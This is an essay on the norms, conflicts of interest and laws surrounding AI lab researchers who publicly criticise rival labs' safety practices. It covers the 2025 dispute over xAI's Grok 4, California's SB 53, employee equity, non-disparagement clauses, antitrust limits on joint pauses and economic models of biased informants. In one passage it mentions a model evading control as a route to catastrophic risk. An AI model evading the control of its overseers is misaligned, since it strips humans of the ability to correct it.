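# When AI researchers publicly criticise rival labs: norms, conflicts of interest and effects on accountability

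## What cross-lab criticism is and why it is disputed

Researchers at AI companies sometimes say in public that a competitor is handling safety badly. In July 2025, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, criticised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had just released its model Grok 4 without publishing any account of its safety tests. TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk’s xAI* quoted his post, in which he disclosed his conflict of interest before making the criticism: "I didn't want to post on Grok safety since I work at a competitor." He added that competition was not his reason. Barak had the expertise to judge what was missing, but he also worked for a company that stood to gain if customers left xAI.

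In cross-lab criticism, someone who works at one AI developer (a "lab") publicly faults another developer's safety practice. The critic nearly always has a conflict of interest, a stake such as shares, salary or loyalty that could bias what they say or leave out. Disclosure means telling the audience about that stake, as Barak did.

Cross-lab criticism differs from whistleblowing, in which people report on their own employer, usually from inside knowledge, and which some laws protect. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, forbids AI developers to punish staff who handle the risk of serious incidents for reporting evidence of catastrophic danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior. A post like Barak's would fall outside that protection both because it concerned another company and because he addressed it to the public. Staff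 also criticise their own employers publicly. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a warning about the industry, two current colleagues publicly confirmed some of what he said, as Fortune (2026) reported. One of them, Samuel Marks, had joined Barak in criticising xAI the year before.

Outsiders are a third group of critics. One is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk and grades the companies. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) told xAI to publish its evaluations, Google DeepMind to publish its full whistleblowing policy and OpenAI to replace the safety staff it had lost. The institute sells no rival chatbot, but it has long advocated aggressive action, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out. Its grades also depend heavily on what companies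 choose to reveal. The 2026 grades rested largely on public documents, supplemented by a survey that four of the nine companies never answered.

Some people don't fit neatly into any of these groups. Dan Hendrycks, who defended xAI in the Grok 4 dispute, advised the company while directing the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

### Who speaks, and who approves

Cross-lab criticism takes four forms, which commit the critic's employer to very different degrees. Companies seldom publish their rules on who must approve such criticism, so part of what follows is inference from its form.

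A **personal post** commits only its author. Barak and Marks wrote under their own names on X. TechCrunch asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment and got no reply, so neither company endorsed or disowned its researcher. TechCrunch did not report whether either man had asked permission. An employer that stays silent benefits from any damage the post does to a rival and never has to defend it.

In a **published test of a rival's model**, or cross-lab evaluation, a team runs safety tests on another developer's system and reports the results. This gives readers a method to examine as well as an opinion. If the report carries the name of the team's company, someone with authority to use that name approved its release. If the rival granted special access, it may also have negotiated a say in publication.

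An **executive's essay or leaked memo** is harder to classify. A chief executive who writes about a competitor speaks for the company in practice, even with a disclaimer, and largely approves the text personally. A leaked memo was approved only for staff, and whoever leaked it chose to show it to outsiders. The memo may not reveal the executive's real opinion of the rival, because what executives tell employees can be as calculated as what they tell the public.

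A company makes an **official statement** in its own name. Lawyers and communications staff normally review the wording first, and the company is responsible if the statement is false.

### What labs are held to

Critics usually judge a rival lab by documents such as its system cards. A system card, or model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its safety tests and their results. Good practice is to publish the card when the model is released, but Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had both released models before their cards. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability).

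A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first from a major AI company, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, based on an idea from a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023) described the policy's logic as if-then: if a model shows a certain dangerous capability, the company will neither deploy it nor train a more powerful one until specified safeguards are in place. One trigger was a model that would give real practical help to someone building a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The safeguards required for such a model included security good enough to keep non-state actors from stealing it, and a deployed version that never gave such help even when world experts tried to extract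 it.

Outsiders can verify from public material whether a lab has a safety framework, but whether the framework is any good is a judgement. xAI eventually published one that allowed deployment only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger that a capable system pursues goals its makers never intended. A company can therefore meet the norm of publishing a framework without easing its critics' concerns.

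Twenty leading companies have also made promises to governments by signing the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreed in May 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals and puts these commitments among the two lightest.

### Which duties are now law

When Barak posted, no American statute required xAI to publish a system card. California was the first to change that, with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments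 and the results, which they can do in a system card. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue. The California Legislature found that, under voluntary practice, "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Barak and Marks had made a similar complaint two months earlier, though the text does not link the finding to them.

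The act leaves many safety issues open to dispute. It defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through one of a few listed routes, such as weapons assistance or a model evading control. Barak also complained that xAI's companion chatbots worsen emotional dependence, which SB 53 does not require developers to report on. Developers set their own danger thresholds and may change their framework if they publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The ban on misleading safety statements covers only what a developer says about its own models, so a lab that misdescribes a rival's models does not breach it.

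New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 report by the legal news service Mondaq. Illinois requires third-party evaluation, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used any. According to CSIS's comparison, the European Union's regime covers more models and a wider set of harms than any of the American state laws.

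At the start of December 2026, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that one of the bill's two sponsors was revising it so that stricter state laws would survive.

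Companies in the United States therefore still choose whether to give the federal government access to models before release, whether to keep the Seoul commitments and, in California and New York, whether to allow outside evaluators. No state requires a company to include a promise to pause in its framework.

### Anthropic and the race to the top

Much cross-lab criticism follows a division that dates from 2021, when seven former OpenAI employees, many of them senior, founded Anthropic. Vox reported in 2023 that they said they wanted to build a safety-first company. OpenAI declined to comment. The founding was itself a judgement on OpenAI, and Anthropic has marketed itself on safety ever since. Vox also raised the suspicion that it is self-serving for a company to claim it must raise billions to do safety research.

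Anthropic's answer is the "race to the top", the theory that a leading lab's good safety practice pushes its competitors to match it. If the leader adopts a demanding practice and stays competitive, other labs can no longer claim that doing so would put them too far behind. Customers, recruits and regulators then come to expect the practice, and the remaining labs adopt it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied the phrase to safety frameworks in 2023 and presented them as a prototype for regulation rather than a substitute for it. Criticism matters in this theory because labs with weaker practices feel no pressure until somebody points out that they are behind.

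Other labs published frameworks after Anthropic did. Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* that the resemblance does not prove Anthropic influenced them, since the companies also faced the same regulatory pressure. The Seoul commitments, for example, came only eight months after Anthropic's policy.

The race-to-the-top theory met a harder test in 2026, when Anthropic revised its policy. Its promise to delay dangerous models no longer applies if it believes it has no lead over competitors, as City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in remarks to Time that PC Gamer repeated. Anthropic warned in the policy document that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Competition would then lower safety standards,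 when the theory expects it to raise them. This suggests that competition may spread undemanding practices, such as publishing a document, but that it did not sustain the far more demanding promise to delay dangerous models.

The people involved often know one another. CNN (2026) described senior staff moving between companies as normal for the industry. Paul Christiano, for example, was a senior scientist at OpenAI before he founded the Alignment Research Center, which proposed the idea behind Anthropic's policy. He also became one of the first trustees of the body that elects part of Anthropic's board. A critic of a rival lab may be talking about former colleagues or a future employer, even if they hold no shares and have signed no contracts.

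### The case for listening and the case against

Defenders of cross-lab criticism first point out that AI labs face little other scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems face less rigorous outside checking than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and that most outside assessors work from public information. People at competing labs have run the same kinds of test and know which omissions matter. In July 2025 they were also enforcing a norm that no American regulator could.

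This argument is persuasive about expertise but weaker about access. Barak could point out that xAI had published nothing, but he could not say what the company had done. When Hendrycks replied that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, nobody outside the company could verify it. Brundage and colleagues propose auditors free of commercial influence rather than competitors, with mandatory disclosure of financial ties and a cooling-off period for anyone moving between industry and auditing. Any employee of a rival lab would fail that standard. The best argument for listening to competitors is that they are available now, while such auditors mostly are not.

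Opponents see cross-lab criticism as salesmanship or, worse, as an attempt at regulatory capture, which means bending the rules to suit a company they are supposed to restrain. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks was attacking Anthropic's general warnings about AI, but the charge also applies to criticism of rivals, because if safety talk is a commercial tactic, safety talk about a competitor is a more direct one. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei mean what they say, and called the accusation convenient for those who want AI to move faster. He also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks the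 company profits from the framing. Shapira's objection is harder to answer than Sacks's, because showing that a critic is sincere does not refute it.

The evidence on regulatory capture is mixed. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what industry already does, which benefits a lab whose practices become the standard. But the classic capture strategy is to impose costs on small newcomers, and both SB 53 and Anthropic's own proposal to legislators put their main duties on the largest developers. A narrower suspicion remains, that complying with such rules costs Anthropic little and costs more for a large rival with less documentation.

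Opponents also worry that public criticism erodes trust between labs. Labs have reasons to warn one another about attacks and to let rivals test their models, but a company will reveal less if it expects every weakness it discloses to make the news. Barak's reluctance to post suggests that researchers already feel some similar restraint. The objection fits the Grok 4 episode poorly, though, because critics faulted xAI for publishing nothing.

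The two sides are partly addressing different questions. A critic's motive doesn't affect whether xAI had published a system card, but it bears heavily on which companies the critic singles out and what they never say about their own employer. Marks partly addressed that concern in July 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had problems with their own release practices.

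## What employment, shares and contracts do to a critic

Barak told his readers that he worked at a competitor, which disclosed that he had a stake in the dispute but not how large it was. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 made it possible to estimate such stakes for its staff. The sums are enormous, but they better explain why someone would avoid trouble with their own employer than why they would attack a rival.

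### What the staff of Anthropic and OpenAI own

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), soon fell back to about $83, and then recovered. They closed at $121.04 on 3 December (finanzen.at, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week*), before Anthropic had reported any quarterly results as a listed company.

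OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported, but later delayed its plans. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought it would be ready to list in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). That month investors put in about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reported that OpenAI had originally wanted at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion but lowered its target when AI shares fell.

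Anthropic pays its staff partly in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed exercise price, and restricted stock units, which turn into shares once the employee meets certain conditions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) reports 1.77 billion shares under option, at an average exercise price of $2.91, and 1.03 billion under stock units. At $83 each, the shares would be worth $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million for each of 5,300 employees.

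That average is a poor measure of a typical employee's holdings, because it leaves out the cost of exercising the options and because early staff hold far more than recent recruits. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report, gave two outside estimates. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders would hold at least $100 million each. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million in vested equity, which they have already earned through service. If Sacra is right, roughly half the workforce or more has vested less than $1 million. Both firms used models, and Reuters could not verify either figure.

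OpenAI's filing is confidential, so the best evidence about its staff's shares comes from the times they could sell them. *OpenAI-Aktie*, an article on the German site finanzen.net, lists sales of $1.5 billion in November 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in the summer of 2026. The company's valuation rose from $157 billion to $852 billion between the first sale and the last. OpenAI also paid its staff $2.6 billion in stock in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

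### What a 1% change is worth

Suppose an Anthropic employee holds 100,000 options with an exercise price of $1.30, the average for options the company granted in 2024. At the 3 December share price of $121.04, the options are worth 100,000 × ($121.04 − $1.30), or about $11.97 million before tax. A 1% rise in the share price adds 100,000 × $1.21, or about $121,000. For comparison, an administrative job that Anthropic advertised in 2024 paid between $140,000 and $190,000 a year.

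To earn that money by criticising a rival, the employee would have to raise Anthropic's value by 1%, or about $16 billion at finanzen.at's valuation of $1.62 trillion. Even a $10,000 gain would require the criticism to add about $1.3 billion. A post about a missing system card is very unlikely to do that, and nobody could tell whether it had, because the stock had just risen 45.8% in five trading days.

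A lab's founders usually have more money at stake than its researchers. Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds between 230 million and 240 million shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026), so a 1% change in the share price is worth about $280 million or more to each of them. A founder's criticism may also have more influence, for example on a large customer or a legislator. Readers therefore have more reason to discount an executive's essay for financial interest than a researcher's post, even though both authors could truthfully make the same disclosure.

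A researcher's own employer has much more direct influence over them. On 30 September, Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. The remaining $46 billion is a crude average of roughly $8.7 million per employee, and people who leave a company normally forfeit their unvested options. A researcher who angers a manager by criticising a rival risks losing a large sum for a financial gain too small to measure.

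Staff also cannot quickly sell all their shares, so they still have a reason to care about the price. Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and may sell up to another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. Many must then schedule their sales in advance. OpenAI's staff can sell only when the company arranges a sale.

A rival's troubles do not reliably help the critic's employer either. Hindustan Times reported that investors had become less enthusiastic about AI, partly because they feared new obstacles to data-centre construction after the US midterm elections. In the same period that OpenAI cut its target, prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares lowered the valuation under discussion from $1.5 trillion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion. A scandal at one lab that led to strict rules for all labs could likewise cost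 the person who exposed it money.

Employees who give their shares to charity still have a stake in the company, and they may care a great deal about the share price because it affects how much the charity receives. Mint reported that employees who joined Anthropic before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares to charity, and the company will add three times as much. Later recruits can pledge a quarter, which the company will match equally. A safety nonprofit that expects such a gift also has an interest in Anthropic's success.

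### Shares that cross company lines

An employee of one developer may also work for a part-owner of another. Fortune (2026) estimated in June that Amazon owned a mid-to-high-teens percentage of Anthropic. Amazon is also a large investor in OpenAI. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) lists it and the chip maker Nvidia among the companies that committed money to OpenAI in February 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's longest-standing big investor, agreed to invest in Anthropic in November 2025. The Google and Microsoft percentages below do not reflect later funding rounds.

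| Investor | In Anthropic | In OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Worth about $135–160 billion in June 2026 (Fortune's estimate) | $50 billion committed |
| Google | About 14% in early 2025, according to court filings | None known |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion committed | About 27% in October 2025 |
| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion committed | $30 billion committed |

These holdings can bias a critic towards silence. By Fortune's figures, a 1% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Amazon between $1.35 billion and $1.6 billion. That loss would barely affect the value of an Amazon researcher's own shares, but the managers and communications staff who decide what the researcher may publish would have reason to care about it. Microsoft also has a customer to protect, because Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft as part of the investment deal.

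The same holdings can also encourage researchers to criticise rivals. A Google DeepMind researcher who criticises OpenAI helps both Google's models and its investment in Anthropic. Criticising Anthropic helps Google's models but hurts that investment. The disclosure "I work at a competitor" is true in both cases, so readers have to guess how the criticism affects Google's interests.

A critic may also own shares in the lab they criticise. OpenAI's share sales included former employees, and former Anthropic staff also hold equity, so someone who moves from one lab to the other may still have shares in the first. Criticism that would lower the value of the critic's own shares deserves more trust for that reason, but readers can only take the shares into account if the critic discloses them.

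### What an employer can prevent

The US constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private companies. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. A lab can therefore generally require staff to get permission before they post about a competitor. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, but it is unclear whether a complaint about a rival's system card would count as political.

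A planned stock-market listing gives lawyers another reason to restrict what staff say. American securities law limits how a company may promote itself before it sells shares to the public, so lawyers commonly tell staff not to comment publicly on the business during that period. An employee's post saying that a competitor's product is dangerous could look like an attempt to promote the employer's own. Once the company has listed, careless posts can also reveal information that investors do not have. Anthropic recently went through this process, and OpenAI is still preparing for it.

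Employers have more control over research papers than over posts, which a researcher can write at home in ten minutes. A paper uses the company's computers, carries its name and usually needs its approval. Internal reviewers may block a paper because it is wrong, reveals confidential methods or would embarrass someone, and outsiders seldom learn which reason applied.

The best-known example is Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. In 2020 Google told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying, and Google ended her employment, saying it was accepting her resignation. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant research and fell short of the company's standard for publication. Gebru and many colleagues considered this censorship.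 Her paper criticised a technology that Google itself used, so the case shows the power a lab has over its employees' papers when it must approve them, but not how it would treat a paper about a competitor.

Company approval of publications distorts the public record even if everything published is accurate. If a company releases studies of its rivals' weaknesses but withholds studies of weaknesses it shares with them, readers will draw a false comparison from true findings. Checking the published papers cannot correct this, because the missing evidence is in the unreleased ones.

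### Non-disparagement clauses

A non-disparagement clause can silence a critic even after they have left the company. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention that the agreement existed. People who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year without signing, said the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

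Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. OpenAI then dropped the clauses from its standard departure papers and released former employees from them, except where both sides had promised not to disparage each other. Even if the company never carried out the threat, the clause gave a former employee with most of their savings in OpenAI stock a strong reason to keep quiet.

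Such clauses matter especially for cross-lab criticism because researchers often move between competitors. A former OpenAI employee at Anthropic may understand OpenAI's safety practice better than any of their new colleagues, but the clause would stop them from criticising it publicly. Public criticism would then come disproportionately from people who had never worked at the lab they were criticising.

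*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a post alleging that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and retreated only after the outcry over OpenAI. An Anthropic co-founder had publicly described the agreements as ambiguous. The post, citing former employees, claims that the clauses were explicit and that the co-founder's description was false. The wording of the agreements would settle this dispute better than either side's description.

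In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement clauses in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns about the company, and to let anyone who signed one disclose that it existed. Neither that promise nor OpenAI's change of policy removes the duty to keep trade secrets, so a researcher who has changed labs can now call the old one careless but usually cannot publish the internal documents that would prove it.

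### Which laws protect a critic

California's SB 53 protects staff only when they report a danger posed by their own employer, and the anonymous reporting channel it requires large developers to have is also internal. It would not protect an OpenAI researcher who complained about xAI, even if the researcher went to the state's Attorney General instead of posting on X.

Some older laws are broader. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency, and its text does not require the lawbreaker to be their employer. The federal Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report violations of securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, even if they don't work for the company they report. Their own employer may not punish them for reporting it. A researcher with evidence that a rival had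 misled investors about its safety tests could therefore report this to the Commission with some protection.

When a company goes public, its staff also come under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's employees gained this protection in November. xAI has merged with SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, so its staff have a similar claim. OpenAI's employees will not gain the protection until the company lists.

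All these laws concern reports of illegal conduct, and they mainly protect people who report to officials or managers. Conduct can be reckless but legal, as xAI's failure to publish a system card was in July 2025. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would extend protection to reports of serious AI dangers that break no existing law. As introduced, however, it covers only reports made to authorities or within the company, not posts on X. A researcher who publicly criticises a competitor therefore depends almost entirely on their employer's tolerance.

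### Why labs may criticise each other but hesitate to agree

Labs that want a competitor to behave more safely could try to negotiate common rules with it instead of criticising it, but competition law makes some such agreements risky. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Under the per se rule, courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

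A joint pause in AI development could count as a restriction of output. Felstead works through a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. He finds that the legal risk depends on how the labs arrange it:

- If each lab decides independently, under public pressure but without any agreement, there is little risk, because section 1 requires an agreement.
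- If the labs sign a contract to pause together, there is a considerable risk that a court will apply the per se rule.
- If each lab makes a separate contract with the same auditor, one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work. The auditor's independence would give the labs an argument for the rule of reason, but no certainty.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate competition law.

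Criticism between labs is one source of the public pressure that the first arrangement depends on. An Anthropic researcher can demand that xAI publish its tests without entering into any agreement. Public criticism is therefore legally safer than negotiation, at least for the most demanding measures. An agreement to publish system cards would be much safer than an agreement to pause, because it would not limit what anyone produces. An agreement among labs to stop criticising one another might attract suspicion, because it would suppress competition over safety.

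Felstead wants Congress or the regulators to create a safe harbour, a rule that declares specified kinds of cooperation lawful in advance. He argues that uncertainty deters labs even from cooperation that a court would probably allow. Until 2024, the government had official guidelines on how it would assess joint projects between competitors. That year, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on safety coordination. Guidance would only partly solve the problem, because private parties and state attorneys-general can also sue. Legislation could offer more security, and Felstead notes that Congress has already guaranteed that organisations developing technical standards will be judged under the rule of reason.

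The main objection is that a safe harbour could protect ordinary collusion. The leading labs might agree to delay expensive releases, or adopt a standard that a newcomer could not afford to meet, and justify either as a safety measure. Felstead himself notes that the AI industry is heavily concentrated, which makes this more worrying. Existing law also allows some cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without any special exemption. The case for a safe harbour is therefore strongest for joint pauses, but these agreements would also harm customers most if the safety reasons were a pretext.

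### Loyalty and responsibility

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to a failing organisation. Customers can stop buying and members can leave, which he called exit, or they can stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and therefore more likely to complain. Their complaints carry weight partly because the organisation knows they might still leave.

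Hirschman's account of exit and voice fits researchers worried about their own lab, who can raise the problem internally, or resign and perhaps explain why in public. But it fits a cross-lab critic poorly. Barak could not resign from xAI or threaten to stop buying from it, so xAI lost nothing directly by ignoring him. His criticism could only work through other people, such as customers who might choose another model, engineers who might turn down jobs at xAI, or legislators who might act. The cross-lab critic uses voice to bring about other people's exit, and those customers and engineers may go to the critic's own employer.

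Hirschman's loyal member wants the organisation they criticise to recover, whereas a cross-lab critic is loyal to a competitor that benefits if the criticised lab does not recover. This loyalty does not discourage unfair attacks on the rival, and it discourages the critic from admitting that their own lab has the same fault. When Marks named Anthropic among the companies with problems in their release practices, he gave up some of the advantage his employer might have gained from his post.

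Hirschman's book does apply in one respect, because he noticed that people cannot fully leave an organisation whose output affects everyone. Parents who move their child to a private school still have a reason to care about public schools, because they live in a society that those schools educate. A researcher who believes that a competitor might cause a catastrophe is in the same position, since working for a different company would not protect them from it. That gives them a legitimate reason to speak about a lab they have never worked for. It does not oblige them to post on X, and a private warning to the rival's safety team may achieve more when the rival could fix the problem quickly. But a private warning puts no pressure on a company that has already decided to ignore the problem, and a researcher who then goes public depends on their own employer's goodwill.

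## What theory predicts about criticism from competitors

Readers who know that a rival has a motive to criticise still have to decide how much its accusation should change their minds. That depends on how much more likely the critic was to speak if the accusation was true than if it was false.

### How far an accusation should move a reader

This example uses invented numbers. A reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab skipped important safety tests. A neutral observer criticises the lab with probability 0.8 if it skipped them and 0.1 if it did not. Among 1,000 such labs, 300 skipped the tests, and the observer criticises 240 of those. The observer also wrongly criticises 70 of the other 700. So 240 of the 310 criticised labs skipped the tests, and a reader who hears the criticism should raise their estimate from 30% to 77%.

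A rival gains from accusing a lab of skipping tests even if the accusation is false. Suppose 300 of 1,000 labs skipped the tests, and the rival accuses a lab with probability 0.9 if it skipped them and 0.5 if it did not. The rival then accuses 270 guilty labs and 350 innocent ones, so a reader should be only 44% confident that an accused lab skipped the tests. But if the claim is checkable and someone would expose a false one, the rival has much more to lose by inventing it. If the probability of accusing an innocent lab falls to 0.02, the rival accuses only 14 innocent labs, and the reader's confidence should rise to 95%.

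| Critic | Speaks if tests were skipped | Speaks if they were not | Belief after criticism | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral observer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 77% | 9% |
| Rival, uncheckable claim | 0.9 | 0.5 | 44% | 8% |
| Rival, checkable claim | 0.9 | 0.02 | 95% | 4% |

On these numbers, a rival with a checkable claim deserves more belief than a neutral observer whose opinion nobody can test. The ratio between the two probabilities is 45 for the rival with a checkable claim, 8 for the neutral observer and 1.8 for a rival with an uncheckable claim. It would take four rivals with uncheckable claims, each judging independently, to outweigh one neutral observer, because 1.8 to the fourth power is about 10.5. Barak and Marks were hardly independent, since they work in the same small field and were reacting to the same release.

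Disclosure helps because it shows readers which row of the table applies. A reader who mistook the rival for a neutral observer would be 77% sure when they should be only 44% sure. It takes experiments to find out whether real readers adjust by the right amount.

### When biased informants bring out the truth

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied a decision-maker who depends for information on people with a stake in the decision. They assumed the information is verifiable, so these people can leave things out but cannot lie without being caught.

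A sophisticated decision-maker may not need competing informants. Suppose a lab has scored between 1 and 10 on a safety test and can publish the result at no cost. A lab with a 10 will publish it. Silence then implies 9 or less, so a lab with a 9 publishes too, and so on down the scale until readers assume that a silent lab scored 1. But readers can reason this way only if they know that the test exists, that the lab has a result and that it wants to look safe. Most customers don't know what tests a lab should have run.

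Competition can make up for that ignorance if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed. Roughly, whenever the decision-maker is about to make a choice they would reject if fully informed, at least one informant must prefer the choice they would make instead, and so have a reason to supply the missing facts. For example, OpenAI gains by correcting customers who think xAI is safer than it is, and xAI gains by correcting those who think it is more dangerous than it is. Even a customer who never considers anyone's motives can then reach the right decision. Without such opposed interests, competition is not enough for a naive audience, because all the informants may benefit from the same mistake.

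The Grok 4 dispute partly fits this account. Barak supplied a verifiable fact that many customers would not have known to look for, and xAI could have answered him by publishing its results. Hendrycks's assurance that xAI had tested the model was unverifiable, so it should have persuaded readers much less. A company may keep results private for reasons other than bad results, such as the staff time it takes to write them up, so it would be too harsh to conclude that xAI's results were bad, as a strict reading of the theory implies.

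Many safety disputes involve claims that cannot be fully verified but that a critic cannot invent without some penalty. In *Competition in Costly Talk*, Vaccari (2021) modelled two fully informed people who want opposite decisions and can misreport, but face a penalty, such as lost credibility, that grows with the size of the misstatement. The penalty limits how far each will exaggerate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a critic rates a rival's fault from 0 to 10. If winning the argument is worth 9 to the critic and exaggerating by x points carries a penalty of x², the critic will never exaggerate by more than 3 points. A reader who sees a rating of 8 can therefore rule out a true value below 5.

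The reader still cannot always work out the truth. In the equilibrium Vaccari considers most sensible, both sides sometimes report honestly and sometimes exaggerate. When their reports conflict, the decision-maker knows only that at least one is false. If the penalty for a lie rises ever more steeply with its size, for example in proportion to its square, large exaggerations are more likely than small ones. So a reader should not assume that a critic who exaggerates has done so only slightly.

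Vaccari also finds that if one side has a stronger disincentive to misreport, the other side reveals more. If this applies to AI labs, SB 53's ban on developers making misleading statements about their own models should also make rivals' criticism somewhat more honest, even though the ban does not cover that criticism.

*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) analyses how a manager should consult informants who want to influence a decision. The only procedure that is efficient, robust to collusion and minimal is for the manager to hear people with opposed interests one after another, in public. An exchange on X has roughly this form if the criticised lab replies. A memo that an executive sends only to staff does not, because the rival cannot answer it.

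### Choosing what to find out

Milgrom and Roberts assume that informants already know the facts. A lab that plans to test a rival's model doesn't know the result, but it can choose the test, and that choice alone can mislead people. Suppose customers initially think a model is 30% likely to be unsafe and will abandon it if their estimate reaches 50%. A competitor designs a test that every unsafe model fails, along with three in seven safe ones, and reports every result honestly. Out of 1,000 models, 300 unsafe and 300 safe ones fail, so a failure raises customers' estimate to exactly 50%. The competitor drives customers away 60% of the time, although only 30% of the models are unsafe.

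The criticised lab can respond with a more precise test that separates the safe models from the unsafe ones. However, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) show in *Competition in Persuasion* that competition can increase or decrease the information people receive. Competition is guaranteed to leave people at least as well informed as collusion would, regardless of what the competitors want, only if each competitor can add information on its own. This means that each can bring about any more informative outcome that is feasible for the group, whatever the others do. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) found that competition tends to increase information when the choice of tests is unrestricted and the results are verifiable. In a laboratory experiment, *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), adding a second sender increased the information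 revealed, but not to the full extent.

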